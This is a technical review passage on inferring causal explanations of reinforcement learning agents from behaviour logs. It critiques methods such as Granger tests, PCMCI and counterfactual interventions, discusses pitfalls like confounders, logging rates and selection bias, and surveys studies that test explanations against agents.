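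When GFCI can't tell whether an arrow is causal, both methods assume that it is. When GFCI can't determine the direction, they treat the segment that usually comes first as the cause, which is the only part of Granger's approach they use. In *CIER*, Wang and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that replaying a false cause only makes training less efficient. That may be reasonable for training, but a false cause makes an explanation wrong.

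*ERCI* and *CIER* both illustrate their explanations with a simulated car overtaking another, using 300 and 500 runs respectively. Neither paper specifies whether a trained agent or a script drove the car. In the *ERCI* graph, moving left, accelerating and returning to the lane all affect the result. The arrow from returning to the lane may be partly circular, since a car that crashes while overtaking can't return. GFCI also found signs of a hidden common cause of moving left and accelerating. Wang and colleagues interpret this cause as the intention to overtake, but the algorithm can't identify what a hidden cause is. They describe the explanations as "human-aligned" but didn't test them on people.

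These graphs help explain why some training episodes earned more reward than others, but not why the agent changed lane at a particular moment, because they contain no arrows from the agent's observations to its actions. Training also creates a confounder. As the agent improves, its episodes may contain both more lane changes and higher rewards, even if changing lane has no effect on the reward.

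Wang and colleagues also measured how the new replay methods affected learning in three driving tasks and two robot tasks. *ERCI* reports that the average score over the first 1,000 episodes rose by 20.7% with DDPG and 8.9% with TD3, two standard learning algorithms. Its scores match those in *CIER*, rounded to whole numbers, so they aren't independent evidence. Much of the 20.7% comes from one racetrack task, where the score rose from 19.8 to 33.3. The average gain in the other four tasks was about 9%.

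Faster learning doesn't show that the graph is correct, because replaying segments that merely correlate with high rewards might work just as well. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by basing the replay weights on those correlations instead of a causal graph and comparing the scores.

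## When does a log point to the wrong causes?

A causal graph can speed up training or predict the next action well and still contain the wrong causes. Recording more episodes corrects mistakes that arise by chance, but not those that come from how the agent works or how the log was recorded.

### A cause that only the agent remembers

Suppose an alarm sounds at random in half of all time steps. The agent hears it and retreats two steps later. A lamp lights up one step after each alarm, but the agent ignores the lamp. The log has columns for the lamp and the retreat, and none for the alarm:

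| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, h (not logged) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp, x | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retreat, a | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp xₜ₊₁ and the retreat aₜ₊₂ both equal hₜ, so the lamp always matches the retreat one step later. Adding the lamp to the forecast in a Granger test reduces the error variance from 0.25 to 0, which is the strongest possible result. The lamp would also predict retreats perfectly in new episodes. But unplugging it would not change when the agent retreats.

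*One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on causal discovery from time series, distinguishes predictive causality, where one feature helps to forecast another, from structural causality, where setting one feature changes the other. The lamp is a predictive cause of the retreat but not a structural one, and the alarm is a confounder. The time order doesn't reveal the mistake of taking the lamp for a structural cause, because the lamp does come before the retreat.

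This can happen with any agent that has a memory or receives several past frames at once. Logging the alarm may not be enough to fix it. With a maximum lag of one, the regression leaves out the alarm's value from two steps ago. With a maximum lag of two, the alarm and lamp columns are identical, so the regression can't separate them. If the lamp fails 10% of the time, the columns differ, and a conditional test can find that the lamp adds nothing once the alarm is in the model.

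A log can also contain an accidental experiment. Suppose a technician sometimes switches the lamp on at random to test it, and the log records when. If the agent doesn't retreat after these tests, the lamp isn't the cause. Some algorithms search for such patterns and allow for hidden common causes. Butler and colleagues list one, LPCMCI, which is related to PCMCI. With only the lamp and retreat columns, it couldn't identify the cause of the retreat either, but it could mark the arrow between lamp and retreat as undetermined.

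### Policies that leave nothing to chance

PCMCI and the older PC algorithm both delete arrows by testing for conditional independence, so they rely on faithfulness, the assumption that the causal graph implies every independence in the data. A deterministic policy can violate this assumption.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains the problem with a chain X → Y → Z in which X completely determines Y. For an agent, X could be "the enemy is close", Y "the agent attacks" and Z "the enemy dies". Suppose the agent attacks exactly when the enemy is close, and closeness affects the enemy's death only through the attack. Once we know either whether the enemy is close or whether the agent attacked, the other gives no further information about the enemy's death. PC therefore leaves out the arrows from closeness and attack to death, and the resulting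 graph shows neither as a cause of the enemy's death.

The problem is worse when two features always agree and the agent reads only one of them. As with the player's colour and the power-up, conditioning on either feature removes the other's arrow, and Lasso's choice between them is arbitrary. No algorithm can do better from the log alone, because the log would be exactly the same whichever feature the agent read. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about direction, which is that observations can't show which of two variables is the cause if one determines the other. It mentions earlier work that can find the direction for some non-linear functions, but not for linear ones. That work doesn't help with two yes-or-no features, because every function between them is linear.

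Faithfulness can also fail without a deterministic policy. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists rules such as "exactly one of two switches is on" among the causes. An algorithm that starts by testing pairs of variables can find no link between either switch and the outcome, just as a linear regression does, and delete both arrows before it tests the switches together.

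#### What can an algorithm recover?

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm called DGES, which isn't specific to time series. It first finds the smallest groups of features in which one is determined by the rest. It then searches for a good graph, ignoring any independence that these groups create. Finally, it searches exhaustively among the features in the groups and their neighbours. This works if the true graph explains the independences in the data with fewer arrows than any other graph could.

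Suppose a log contains a threat level that is the sum of two other features, and the agent attacks with a probability that depends only on this sum. PC can delete every arrow into the attack, because the threat level adds no information about the attack once the two features are known, and the features add none once the threat level is known. An exhaustive search would keep one arrow, from the threat level to the attack, because the alternative needs two, one from each feature. But a neural network that receives the two features separately and adds them internally would produce the same log, and the graph with two arrows would then be correct. The programmer can find out which graph is correct by checking whether the threat level is one of the network's inputs. If two features are identical, the graphs that use one or the other have the same number of arrows, so DGES has no basis for choosing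 between them.

Yang and colleagues instead assume linear causal relationships and require every effect to have at least one source of variation that its cause lacks. An action that combines two independent sensor readings meets this requirement even if the policy is deterministic, because each reading lacks the other's variation, but an action that copies a single reading does not. Among other conditions, the data must also contain enough information to separate the sources, for example because the sources are non-Gaussian.

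#### Randomness in the right place

Exploration noise solves part of the problem by making the agent sometimes act at random. Yu and colleagues added it to the policy in LunarLander. If an agent with two actions chooses at random in 5% of steps, a log of 10,000 steps contains about 500 random choices, about 250 of which differ from what the agent would normally do. In those steps, the agent attacks a distant enemy or spares a close one, which separates the effect of the attack from the effect of closeness.

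Random actions don't help identify what causes the agent's actions, so to separate two features that always agree, an experimenter has to change what the agent observes. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) states more generally that only interventions can identify a deterministic variable, because they break its dependence on its causes. Adding random numbers to the finished log, as Dhami and Kersting did, isn't a substitute, because the agent never reacted to those numbers.

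In a simulated game, the environment may be deterministic too. Butler and colleagues give an example in which X affects Y but Y doesn't affect X:

Xₜ = 3.9Xₜ₋₁(1 − Xₜ₋₁)
Yₜ = 3.7Yₜ₋₁(1 − Yₜ₋₁ − 0.2Xₜ₋₁).

Rearranging the second equation gives Xₜ₋₁ from two values of Y, and the first equation then gives Xₜ. Y therefore predicts X without affecting it, and Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger test would report a false arrow from Y to X. This could happen with a linear test, which can't use X's own past properly. With a perfect predictor, X's own past would be enough to predict X, so the false arrow would disappear. But Y's own past would also be enough to predict Y, so the test would miss the real arrow from X to Y.

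### Logging too slowly or too quickly

Slow logging can make delayed effects look instantaneous, and it can also change which delayed arrows appear in the causal graph. Suppose A affects B one step later, B affects C one step after that, and A is random at every step. If the log keeps only every second step, A predicts C in the next row, but B has no visible connection with either. The graph therefore misses both real arrows and shows only an arrow from A to C, leaving out B's role between them.

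The sign can change too. Say that a self-driving car overcorrects, so that its distance from the centre of the lane, d, follows dₜ₊₁ = −0.8dₜ plus some noise. The agent's steering responds to the last distance, aₜ₊₁ = dₜ. If the log keeps every second step, the steering in one row is related to the distance in the previous row by

aₜ₊₂ = dₜ₊₁ = −0.8dₜ + noise.

The agent's response is positive, but the coefficient estimated from the log is negative. T-SCE, the procedure used to choose between "because" and "although" for Killer, would therefore produce the wrong word.

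Logging more often than the agent decides causes a different problem. Some game-playing agents choose an action and repeat it for four frames. If the log has a row for every frame, the previous action perfectly predicts the current one in three of every four rows, which makes the previous action look like a very strong cause.

The simplest solution for an artificial agent is to record one row per decision, with the observation the agent used and the action it chose. This is usually impossible for animals or human drivers, because nobody knows exactly when they decide. Logging once per decision doesn't correct the arrows between state features if the environment changes several times between decisions, so those arrows may need a separate log, recorded more often.

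### Features that change slowly

Most features in a game resemble their own recent values. This property, called autocorrelation, can make unrelated features look linked. In 200 independent rows, the correlation between two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.07. If each feature instead keeps 95% of its distance from its average from one step to the next, the correlation over 200 rows typically differs from zero by about 0.31, as it would with only 10 independent rows. A standard correlation test at the 0.05 threshold would then find a link roughly two times in three.

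A Granger test avoids much of this problem by including the predicted feature's own past, but only if the chosen lags capture how that feature changes. PCMCI reduces the problem further.

Slow features also make it hard to identify the lag between a feature and the agent's response. A feature that carries over 95% of its value at each step has a correlation of 0.86 with its value three steps earlier. A method may therefore select the value from three steps ago as the cause when the agent responds to the current one, which would make an agent without memory appear to have it.

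Because agents' logs contain many separate episodes, a researcher can check the p-values by pairing the features of one episode with the actions of another and running the test again. The agent can't have reacted to events in a different episode, so the p-values are unreliable if far more than 5% of these tests find a link at the 0.05 threshold. Shuffling the rows within each episode wouldn't reveal the problem, because it removes the autocorrelation along with any real effects. Mismatched episodes can also show links because two features both change with elapsed time, and adding a column for the time step may remove those links.

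### Logs that mix policies

If a log covers several stages of training, the stage can be a confounder. Suppose an early policy attacks in 10% of steps and holds a coin in 10%, while a late policy does each in 90%. In neither policy does the choice to attack depend on the coin. In a log with equal numbers of steps from both, the agent attacks 82% of the time when it holds a coin and 18% of the time when it doesn't. A method that doesn't account for the stage would give the coin as a strong reason for attacking.

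Adding a column for the stage fixes this example, because the coin doesn't predict the attack within either stage, but it doesn't help if the agent's reasons change between stages. If the early policy runs away from nearby enemies and the late one attacks them, a single linear coefficient for "an enemy is near" averages two opposite effects and may be zero. The researcher then has to estimate a separate graph for each stage or stop training before recording the log.

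*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* uses extra nodes to represent the context that each dataset comes from. The CD-NOD algorithm adds a variable for the time or source of the data and uses changes in the relationships between variables to infer their direction. But Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, point out that CD-NOD can follow changes in the strength of an arrow, but not arrows that appear, disappear or reverse. Training an agent can cause all three of these changes in the graph's structure.

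A mixed log violates the assumption of causal stationarity, which Butler and colleagues define as the causal model staying the same over time. Unlike the stability that a VAR needs, causal stationarity allows the features' averages and variances to change. For example, a random walk adds a random number to its last value at every step, so its variance keeps growing even though the rule stays the same. Likewise, an agent with a fixed policy follows the same rule before and after the enemy dies.

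### Choosing which rows to keep

Researchers often analyse only part of a log, and this selection can make a factor appear to influence an agent's behaviour when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a power-up in half of its encounters with an enemy, and attacks half the time whether or not it has the power-up. It dies if and only if it attacks without the power-up. If researchers keep only the episodes it survives, the agent attacks in half of the remaining encounters with the power-up and in none of those without. It then appears to attack because it has the power-up, an explanation so sensible that an expert would have no reason to doubt it.

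Selecting rows by what the agent saw before it acted is safer than selecting them by what happened afterwards, provided the log includes everything else that affects the action. T-SCE's contexts select rows in this safer way when they depend only on which objects were on the board before the action. Such contexts remove useful variation, but they don't create a link between the power-up and the attack, as selecting by later events can.

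For MicroRTS, Zhang and colleagues first keep only the rows in which at least one feature has changed, which also selects by outcome. Suppose two unrelated features each change in 10% of all rows. Among the rows kept, the second feature changes in 10% of those where the first changes and in all of those where it doesn't, so the two look related. The distortion is probably much smaller in their analysis, because it has many features and its regressions predict changes from current values instead of from other changes. They could measure the distortion by repeating the analysis with every row.

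Howard and Kunze describe tsFCI, a time-series version of FCI that can mark a link as a possible result of how the data were selected. But it can't restore deleted episodes, so it's better to keep failed episodes in the log.

### Does a large coefficient mean a real cause?

The Granger test ranks arrows by p-value, while T-SCE ranks reasons by the size of their coefficients. In *Causal structure learning from time series*, Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) found that large coefficients can be a better guide than small p-values. Their four simple algorithms won a 2019 competition on climate data, coming first in 18 of the 34 categories and a close second in another 13.

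One of the algorithms, SLARAC, fits a VAR to many random samples of the rows, using a random number of lags each time. It adds up each coefficient's absolute values across the samples and scores each possible arrow by its largest total at any lag. Weichwald and colleagues noticed that their predictions became considerably less accurate when they normalised the data or ranked arrows by T-statistics, which divide each coefficient by its standard error.

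They explain this with data that have no time order. In the example of how LiNGAM finds directions, v was the sum of u and an independent e. The coefficient was 1 for predicting v from u and 0.5 for predicting u from v. The real direction has the larger coefficient because v contains u's variation as well as e's. After standardising, both coefficients are 0.71, so they no longer indicate the direction.

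In Weichwald and colleagues' simulations with 50 variables and 200 rows, raw coefficients were better than T-statistics at identifying real arrows when all the noise terms had the same variance. The two did about equally well when the researchers rescaled the variables to have equal variances, and T-statistics did better when they made the variances decrease from causes to effects.

The advantage therefore depends on units that match the way the data arose, such as air pressure measured in the same unit at different places. An agent's log has no such common unit, because it mixes distances, points and yes-or-no features. In Lasso's list of what follows when Killer hits the enemy, the score ranks above the enemy's death only because of its units. If the programmer had recorded the score in tens of points, its coefficient would be 0.434, below the 0.483 for the enemy's death. Weichwald and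 colleagues recommend normalising as a reasonable first step when the natural scale is unknown. The time order already gives the direction of delayed arrows, so the clue from the variances is less needed there.

Averaging absolute values can detect an effect that changes with the situation, which Dhami and Kersting's averages could miss. If a nearby enemy has an effect of +0.5 in half of the samples and −0.5 in the other half, the ordinary average is zero but the average absolute value is 0.5. However, this score doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative, so it can't be used to choose between "because" and "although" in an explanation. Irrelevant features also get scores above zero, since chance errors no longer cancel.

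Resampling also shows which arrows are stable. For an agent's log, it's best to resample whole episodes, because neighbouring rows are too similar to count as separate evidence. Neither resampling nor averaging over episodes can reveal a mistake that every episode repeats, such as the false arrow from the lamp to the retreat.

### Human drivers and rare events

Howard and Kunze tested ten discovery methods on logs of road traffic. Each scene has two cars in a convoy and a third car that drives independently. The second car in the convoy responds when the lead car changes speed, so the correct graph has one arrow, from the lead car to the follower. The methods received either the speeds or the accelerations of the three cars.

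They used 50 scenes from Palo Alto, 3,395 from German motorways and a set of simulated scenes with scripted drivers. They measured accuracy with the F₁ score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that a method finds. A perfect graph scores 1. If one of six possible arrows is real, drawing all six would score 0.29, and drawing each with a probability of one half would score about 0.24 on average.

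A multivariate Granger test and TiMINo, a method that checks whether prediction errors are independent of possible causes, scored close to 1 on the simulated scenes. The best score on real traffic was about 0.565, from DYNOTEARS. VARLiNGAM failed almost completely. Howard and Kunze suggest that the noise may have been Gaussian, but they didn't confirm this. All these scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they come from the best settings for each method, which a researcher couldn't choose without knowing the correct graph.

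Howard and Kunze attribute much of the gap to two differences. The scripted drivers always reacted after half a second, while people's reaction times vary. The simulated scenes also lasted 50 to 70 seconds and contained 12 interactions between the convoy cars, while the real scenes typically lasted 30 seconds or less and contained a few at most. Howard and Kunze call this shortage of informative events causal sparsity.

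Both problems are easier to solve with artificial agents. A fixed policy often has a constant delay, and a simulator can produce thousands of episodes. If an agent rarely meets an emergency, the programmer can start more episodes just before one. Choosing these starting points by the situation, rather than by how the agent responded, avoids creating a false reason through selection. But the near-perfect scores on simulated scenes may not carry over to neural networks, because the scripted follower used a simple control rule that suited the linear methods. The task was also easier than explaining a policy, since it had only three cars and a single arrow.

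#### Simulating the missing events

In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), Howard and Kunze tried to get around the shortage of events. They extracted each driver's decisions to change speed, then simulated four versions of each pair of decisions: with both, without the first, without the second and without either. In the most successful version of the method, the lead car's braking counts as a cause of the follower's braking if three things are true:

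- There is no collision when both cars brake.
- There is a collision when only the lead car brakes.
- There is no collision when neither brakes.

A similar rule covers cases where the lead car speeds up, making it safe for the follower to speed up too. On 3,396 motorway scenes, this version had an F₁ score of 0.649, about 0.2 higher than DYNOTEARS. A version that used a reward for safety and speed scored 0.514, and a combination of the two versions scored 0.643.

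The method assumes that drivers want to avoid collisions, so it tests whether a reaction was necessary rather than what the driver was responding to. If the follower had braked because of a warning sign, the simulation could still give the lead car's braking as the cause. A researcher studying an artificial agent can avoid this assumption by running the agent's own policy in the simulator.

### Benchmarks on real data

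*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test built from real measurements. It contains the flow of German rivers, recorded every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. Water flows from one station to the next, so the river map gives the correct causal graph for each region. The two graphs have 651 and 490 arrows, and researchers can extract thousands of smaller test graphs from them.

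Stein and colleagues found that simple strategies still worked in settings where many causal discovery methods performed poorly. One of these strategies draws an arrow from the river with the lower average flow to the one with the higher, because flow usually increases downstream. Another finds the delay at which two series are most closely correlated and treats the earlier one as the cause. The first strategy uses scale, as Weichwald and colleagues' coefficients do, and it works for a reason specific to rivers. We have no similar reason to think that features with larger values in an agent's log are effects.

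They also tried using only the most informative parts of the data, with mixed results, and which parts worked best depended on the method. This suggests that shortening an agent's log to its most eventful moments is risky.

Like agents' logs, the river data has non-linear effects, changing conditions and a hidden common cause, which for rivers is the weather. But an agent's action changes the state that determines its next action, and the rivers have no such feedback because water doesn't flow back upstream. A method that does well on the river data could still fail on agents' logs for this reason.

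Most other real datasets are small, and their correct graphs are less certain. *TimeGraph* (2025) notes that such graphs often represent expert consensus instead of verified facts. Artificial data avoid this problem, but Stein and colleagues warn that such data can make methods look better than they are. *Composable Causality* (2026) tests eight algorithms on artificial data meant to be more demanding. It uses nine graphs, with four to eight variables and maximum lags of two to four steps, and nine kinds of data, including non-linear effects, drift, trends and missing values. It also shows each estimated graph beside the correct one, because an average score can hide a method's particular mistakes.

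The same design would work for agents. A programmer could write scripts that have a memory, ignore one of two matching features, or change their rule halfway through, then count how often each method gives the wrong cause.

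## How can an explanation be checked against the agent?

A trained agent has no script to compare the arrows with, but the programmer knows every input of its policy network and can feed it any state to see which action comes out. This raises an objection to the whole approach. Why estimate the arrows from state to action from a log, which introduces errors, when the programmer can change an input and see whether the action changes?

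### Why not query the network?

For direct arrows into the action, the objection is largely right. Fifteen yes-or-no features have 32,768 possible combinations, and a computer can run the network on all of them. The results would separate the effects of even those features that always agree in the log, such as the player's colour and the power-up. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) draws an arrow from every state feature to the action without using causal discovery, then measures each arrow's strength.

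A researcher may have only a log of the agent's behaviour. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes two situations in which a researcher can't rerun an agent: no realistic simulation exists, for example because the agent acts in the real world, or the agent's owner restricts access. These are good reasons to use a log, but they don't make a causal graph inferred from the log more reliable, and a researcher who can't run the agent can't check the graph against it.

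Déletang and colleagues show how much an analyst has to assume to answer a counterfactual question about an agent. In one of their grid worlds, each of two rooms contains a red and a green reward, and one room opens at random. An unknown agent takes the red reward. They estimate a 99.2% probability that it would also have taken red if the other room had opened, but only after assuming that every agent prefers either red or green and training an example of each. If the unknown agent instead takes whichever reward is nearer, the estimate could be badly wrong.

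Another reply is that people want reasons in terms they recognise. The state in MicroRTS contains 6,912 numbers, and a list of how each one affects the action would help nobody. But Zhang and colleagues calculate their unit counts from the state with fixed formulas, so a programmer could also query the network about counts, by adding a Heavy to the map and seeing what changes. Adding a Heavy has no single effect, though, because it may change the action if placed beside the enemy's base but not if placed in a far corner. A log helps here because it shows where Heavies usually stand, and therefore which positions to average over.

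The third reply is that a query shows only the effect on the next action, while many effects pass through the environment. In an irrigation task that Wang and colleagues use, humidity affects the crop's weight, and the policy waters heavier crops more. Querying the network with a different humidity and the same weight misses this indirect effect. But a programmer can measure it by changing the humidity in a simulator and letting the simulation run.

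Relying on a log is easiest to justify when nobody can run the agent. If someone can run it, the log still helps them choose which of the many possible changes to try.

### Predicting, recovering and intervening

An explanation can be correct in three different senses. One is fidelity, which Zhang and colleagues' accuracy scores for their four test environments measure.

To test the causal discovery method itself, researchers run it on a system whose causal graph they already know, such as a script or a set of equations, and compare the recovered graph with the known one. This can reveal mistakes that a prediction score does not show.

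An intervention tests the explanation on the agent itself. If the agent turned left because of the reward's position, moving the reward should change where it turns.

Some evaluations meet none of these standards. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their explanations had 82% less variance than randomly assigned importance scores, but random scores are unstable by design, so the reduction is less impressive than it sounds. They also report that the important features match domain knowledge, but an agent may have learned something that no expert would recommend.

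### An agent that followed the floor

One of the six cases studied by Déletang and colleagues shows how an explanation can predict an agent's behaviour almost perfectly and still fail when tested by an intervention. An agent starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and has to collect a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is either grass or sand. The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning. Agent A saw only two kinds of maze, sand with the pill on the left and grass with the pill on the right, while agent B saw all four combinations.

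In the two mazes that agent A was trained in, both agents collect the pill nearly every time. The explanation "It turned left because the pill was on the left" predicts agent A's choice in over 98% of runs, so its fidelity is high. We can't tell from a log of these runs whether the explanation is true, because the pill's position and the floor always change together.

To separate them, Déletang and colleagues placed each agent in one of the two familiar mazes and then switched the pill's position at random. They also changed the floor at random in the same way. They used 1,000 runs to estimate the probabilities. From these, we can calculate how much each factor changes the probability of turning left:

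| Comparison | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left or right, as observed | 98.3 points | 99.2 points |
| Pill on the left or right, set by the researchers | 0.9 points | 99.2 points |
| Floor of one type or the other, set by the researchers | 98.3 points | 1.2 points |

Agent A follows the floor and almost completely ignores the pill. (The published results pair grass with turning left, although the training description pairs sand with left. One of the labels must be swapped, but this doesn't affect the size of the difference.)

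The calculation for the pill uses the adjustment formula,

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f),

where "do" means that the researchers set the pill's position. For agent A, the probability of turning left is close to 1 on one floor and close to 0 on the other. Each floor appears about half the time, so the average is about one half, and the published figure is 0.536. Researchers often use this formula to work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. That would fail here because the ordinary log contains no maze with the pill on the left and the other floor, so one of the probabilities has no data behind it. The experiment supplies the missing combinations.

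The intervention disproves the explanation about the pill, but it doesn't identify the floor as the cause. Déletang and colleagues had to think of the floor as a possible cause themselves, which was easy in a maze with two visible differences. They acknowledge that this step takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they don't know how to automate it. Causal discovery could help by listing candidate causes. For agent A's log, the most useful output would be a warning that the pill and the floor are inseparable, rather than a choice between them.

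In another of their cases, an agent sees a cue at the start of a wide corridor and has to turn the correct way at the end. One agent had no internal memory but still chose correctly about 98% of the time, by walking along the left or right wall depending on the cue and later turning to that side. When the researchers pushed it across to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other, whereas an agent with an internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. A log in which the cue predicts the final turn fits both agents, although only one remembers the cue. An agent can therefore use its own position in place of the kind of unlogged memory that misled the Granger test about the lamp.

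### Disturbing the actions

Déletang and colleagues began each experiment with a hypothesis. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead make random changes and use an algorithm to find which ones matter. They ask why a policy earns a high or low return, so their method explains whole episodes rather than single actions.

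The procedure is:

1. Run the trained agent, but add a small random number to each action before carrying it out.
2. Record the states, the actions and the total reward Y.
3. Learn a function τ that condenses the states and actions of an episode into a single number Z, the supposed cause of the return.
4. Learn a second function ω that condenses all the random changes in an episode into a single shift of Z.
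5. Fit the model Y = αZ + noise, apart from a constant.

The algorithm learns all three parts together. It tries to reduce the difference between the distribution of Z and Y in episodes with a given set of random changes and the distribution that the small model predicts after the corresponding shift of Z. If the two distributions agree for many sets of changes, the small model responds to interventions much as the full system does.

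Kekić and colleagues keep τ readable by making it a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature at each time step. Each contribution is a smooth curve, so they can draw them together as a heat map showing which values at which times are associated with a high return. Because the contributions are only added together, τ can't represent effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a torque that helps only when the pendulum is moving fast.

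They first tested the method on ten artificial systems whose correct functions they could calculate, and it recovered those functions almost exactly. They also proved that when a perfect small model exists for systems of a certain type, it is unique apart from its scale and a constant, though real agents may not fit that type. They suspect that many different solutions can fit equally well when the interventions cover only part of the possible range. To discourage such solutions, they add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to normal.

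#### Pendulum and table tennis

In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. Kekić and colleagues disturbed the first 75 of 200 steps and used the reward from the remaining steps as Y. They studied two policies trained with PPO.

For Policy A, the heat map linked high returns to pendulums that start at the bottom right and swing clockwise, and low returns to those that start at the bottom left and swing anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so a good policy should do equally well in both directions. The researchers then confirmed the difference by comparing the average rewards for the two starting areas, which counts as an experiment because the starting positions were random.

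According to the function ω, more negative torque would increase Policy B's return. This was because the policy didn't reliably hold the pendulum upright. It let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then pushed it all the way round to recover. An earlier, linear version of the method also found this problem but missed Policy A's bias. A linear function gives each feature one direction of effect at each step, so it can't capture two separate groups of good and bad trajectories.

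In the second task, a simulated robot arm moved by air-powered artificial muscles had to hit table tennis balls back to a target. High returns were associated with swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low returns with swinging forward too early. The heat maps also suggested that balls towards the outer edge of the table and balls that bounced close to the net were harder. Consistent with this, among 400 balls that the robot missed, more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side.

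Some of these findings have stronger support than others. Kekić and colleagues disturbed only the actions, so only ω describes the effects of changes they made. The maps of the ball's position come from τ and show which trajectories accompanied a low return. This evidence is probably good enough here, because the arm can't influence the ball before touching it, but the check with the missed balls wasn't a new intervention.

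The method also needs a lot of data. For each policy, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of random changes and ran 100 episodes with each. In the pendulum task, this comes to two billion steps, about 2,000 times as many as they used to train the agent. The changes have to be large enough to affect the return but small enough to preserve the policy's usual behaviour, so the researchers increased them only until performance began to fall noticeably.

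These disturbances, like exploration noise, can't show which observations caused an action, so they wouldn't reveal whether agent A in the maze responds to the pill or the floor.

### Changing the state in a model

Wang and colleagues do estimate the effects of observations on actions. They assume that somebody has already drawn the causal graph, including the arrows between state features at the same time step. From the agent's log, they fit an equation for each feature and for the action, with an added noise term. To explain an action, they then:

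1. Calculate which noise values must have occurred to produce the recorded state and action.
2. Raise one feature by a small amount δ and keep the noise the same.
3. Recalculate every feature that it affects, and then the action.
4. Divide the size of the change in the action by δ.

They repeat this with the feature lowered by δ and average the two results. Keeping the noise the same makes this a counterfactual about one particular moment rather than an average over similar moments.

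Wang and colleagues also link copies of the model, one for each time step, to estimate how an earlier state or action affects the current action. In one game of blackjack, a trained agent's earlier choices to draw a card mattered more the closer they were to the final decision. Adding one to the hand's value had about the same effect at any step, because an extra point early in the game is usually still there at the end.

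#### Moving the car or changing the reading

One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the graph. A car starts from rest and has to stop at the end of a road as soon as possible. The policy accelerates fully until the remaining distance, D, is just enough for braking, then brakes fully. (The printed formula swaps these two cases.) The state also contains the distance travelled, X, which the policy doesn't use. Around the start of braking, the importance of both X and D peaks at 0.502. An ordinary saliency method gives X an importance of zero.

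Wang and colleagues consider their answer better because the distance travelled, X, determines the distance left. But there are two ways to intervene on X. Moving the car forward changes both distances and may make the car brake earlier, so an importance of 0.502 is reasonable if the question is about the car and the road. It is wrong if the question is about the policy, because changing only the reading of X that the policy receives has no effect.

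The log can't show the arrow's direction either, because each distance determines the other exactly. If the researchers had drawn the arrow from D to X instead, X would have had no importance.

A small change to a feature can also leave the action the same even when the decision depends on that feature. Far from the braking point, raising D by δ doesn't change the action, so D's importance is zero, even though the car accelerates because the end is far away. In blackjack, the value of the hand is crucial to the decision, but one more point usually doesn't change the choice between drawing and stopping. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, the change in the return that the agent expects. As they admit, this can give importance to features that don't affect the choice. Pests, for example, reduce the harvest whatever the irrigation policy does.

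All these changes take place in a fitted model, so their results are predictions about interventions. Nobody carried out the interventions on the agents to test the predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that errors in the model would bias the importance scores. With access to the policy and a simulator, researchers could run the agent with the same change and compare the result with the prediction.

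### Does the agent rely on the wrong feature?

In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) do run the agent in changed environments. They look for causal confusion, which occurs when an agent has learned to use a feature that merely accompanies the right one. Agent A's use of the floor is an example. Their algorithm has four stages:

1. Find critical states, which they define as states that the agent values more highly than any state it could reach next.
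2. Train a second network on the same task while hiding randomly chosen features, so that it learns a separate policy for each set of visible features.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to an unusual value. The researchers keep only changes that lead to states the agent has rarely visited. With their setting, this means at most once in the recorded data.
4. Run the original policy and the alternatives from that state for a few steps. If the original fails and an alternative does much better, report causal confusion and recommend the alternative's features.

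The comparison in stage 4 is useful because a change may simply make the task impossible. In that case, every policy should fail.

In Gajcin and Dusparic's version of Taxi, each passenger has a description that usually reveals the destination. They deliberately made a policy rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. The algorithm found 16 critical states and tried about nine changes in each. It found confusion in the four states where the taxi was about to drop off a passenger at one of the four destinations, and none at the pick-up points, where the destination doesn't matter. After they trained a new policy that used the destination once the passenger was on board, the algorithm found no confusion.

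In a small traffic environment, researchers trained a policy to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The algorithm found two critical states and reported confusion in one of them, where the light was red but the car in front kept driving. A corrected policy passed, but they had also trained it in an environment where the other car sometimes broke the rules, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the recommended features.

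These results show that the method can find deliberately planted confusion, but not how often it would find a mistake that an agent had learned on its own, or how often it would raise a false alarm. The researchers, who call the work exploratory, also limited the alternatives to four hand-picked sets of features in Taxi and three in the traffic task, and did their own inspection of the reported states.

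Gajcin and Dusparic's definition of a critical state may leave out some of the most important moments. They motivate it with a self-driving car that reacts wrongly just before a collision, but that state wouldn't count as critical because it has a low value and braking leads to a better one. The researcher would have to choose emergency states in another way.

### A protocol for checking a causal graph

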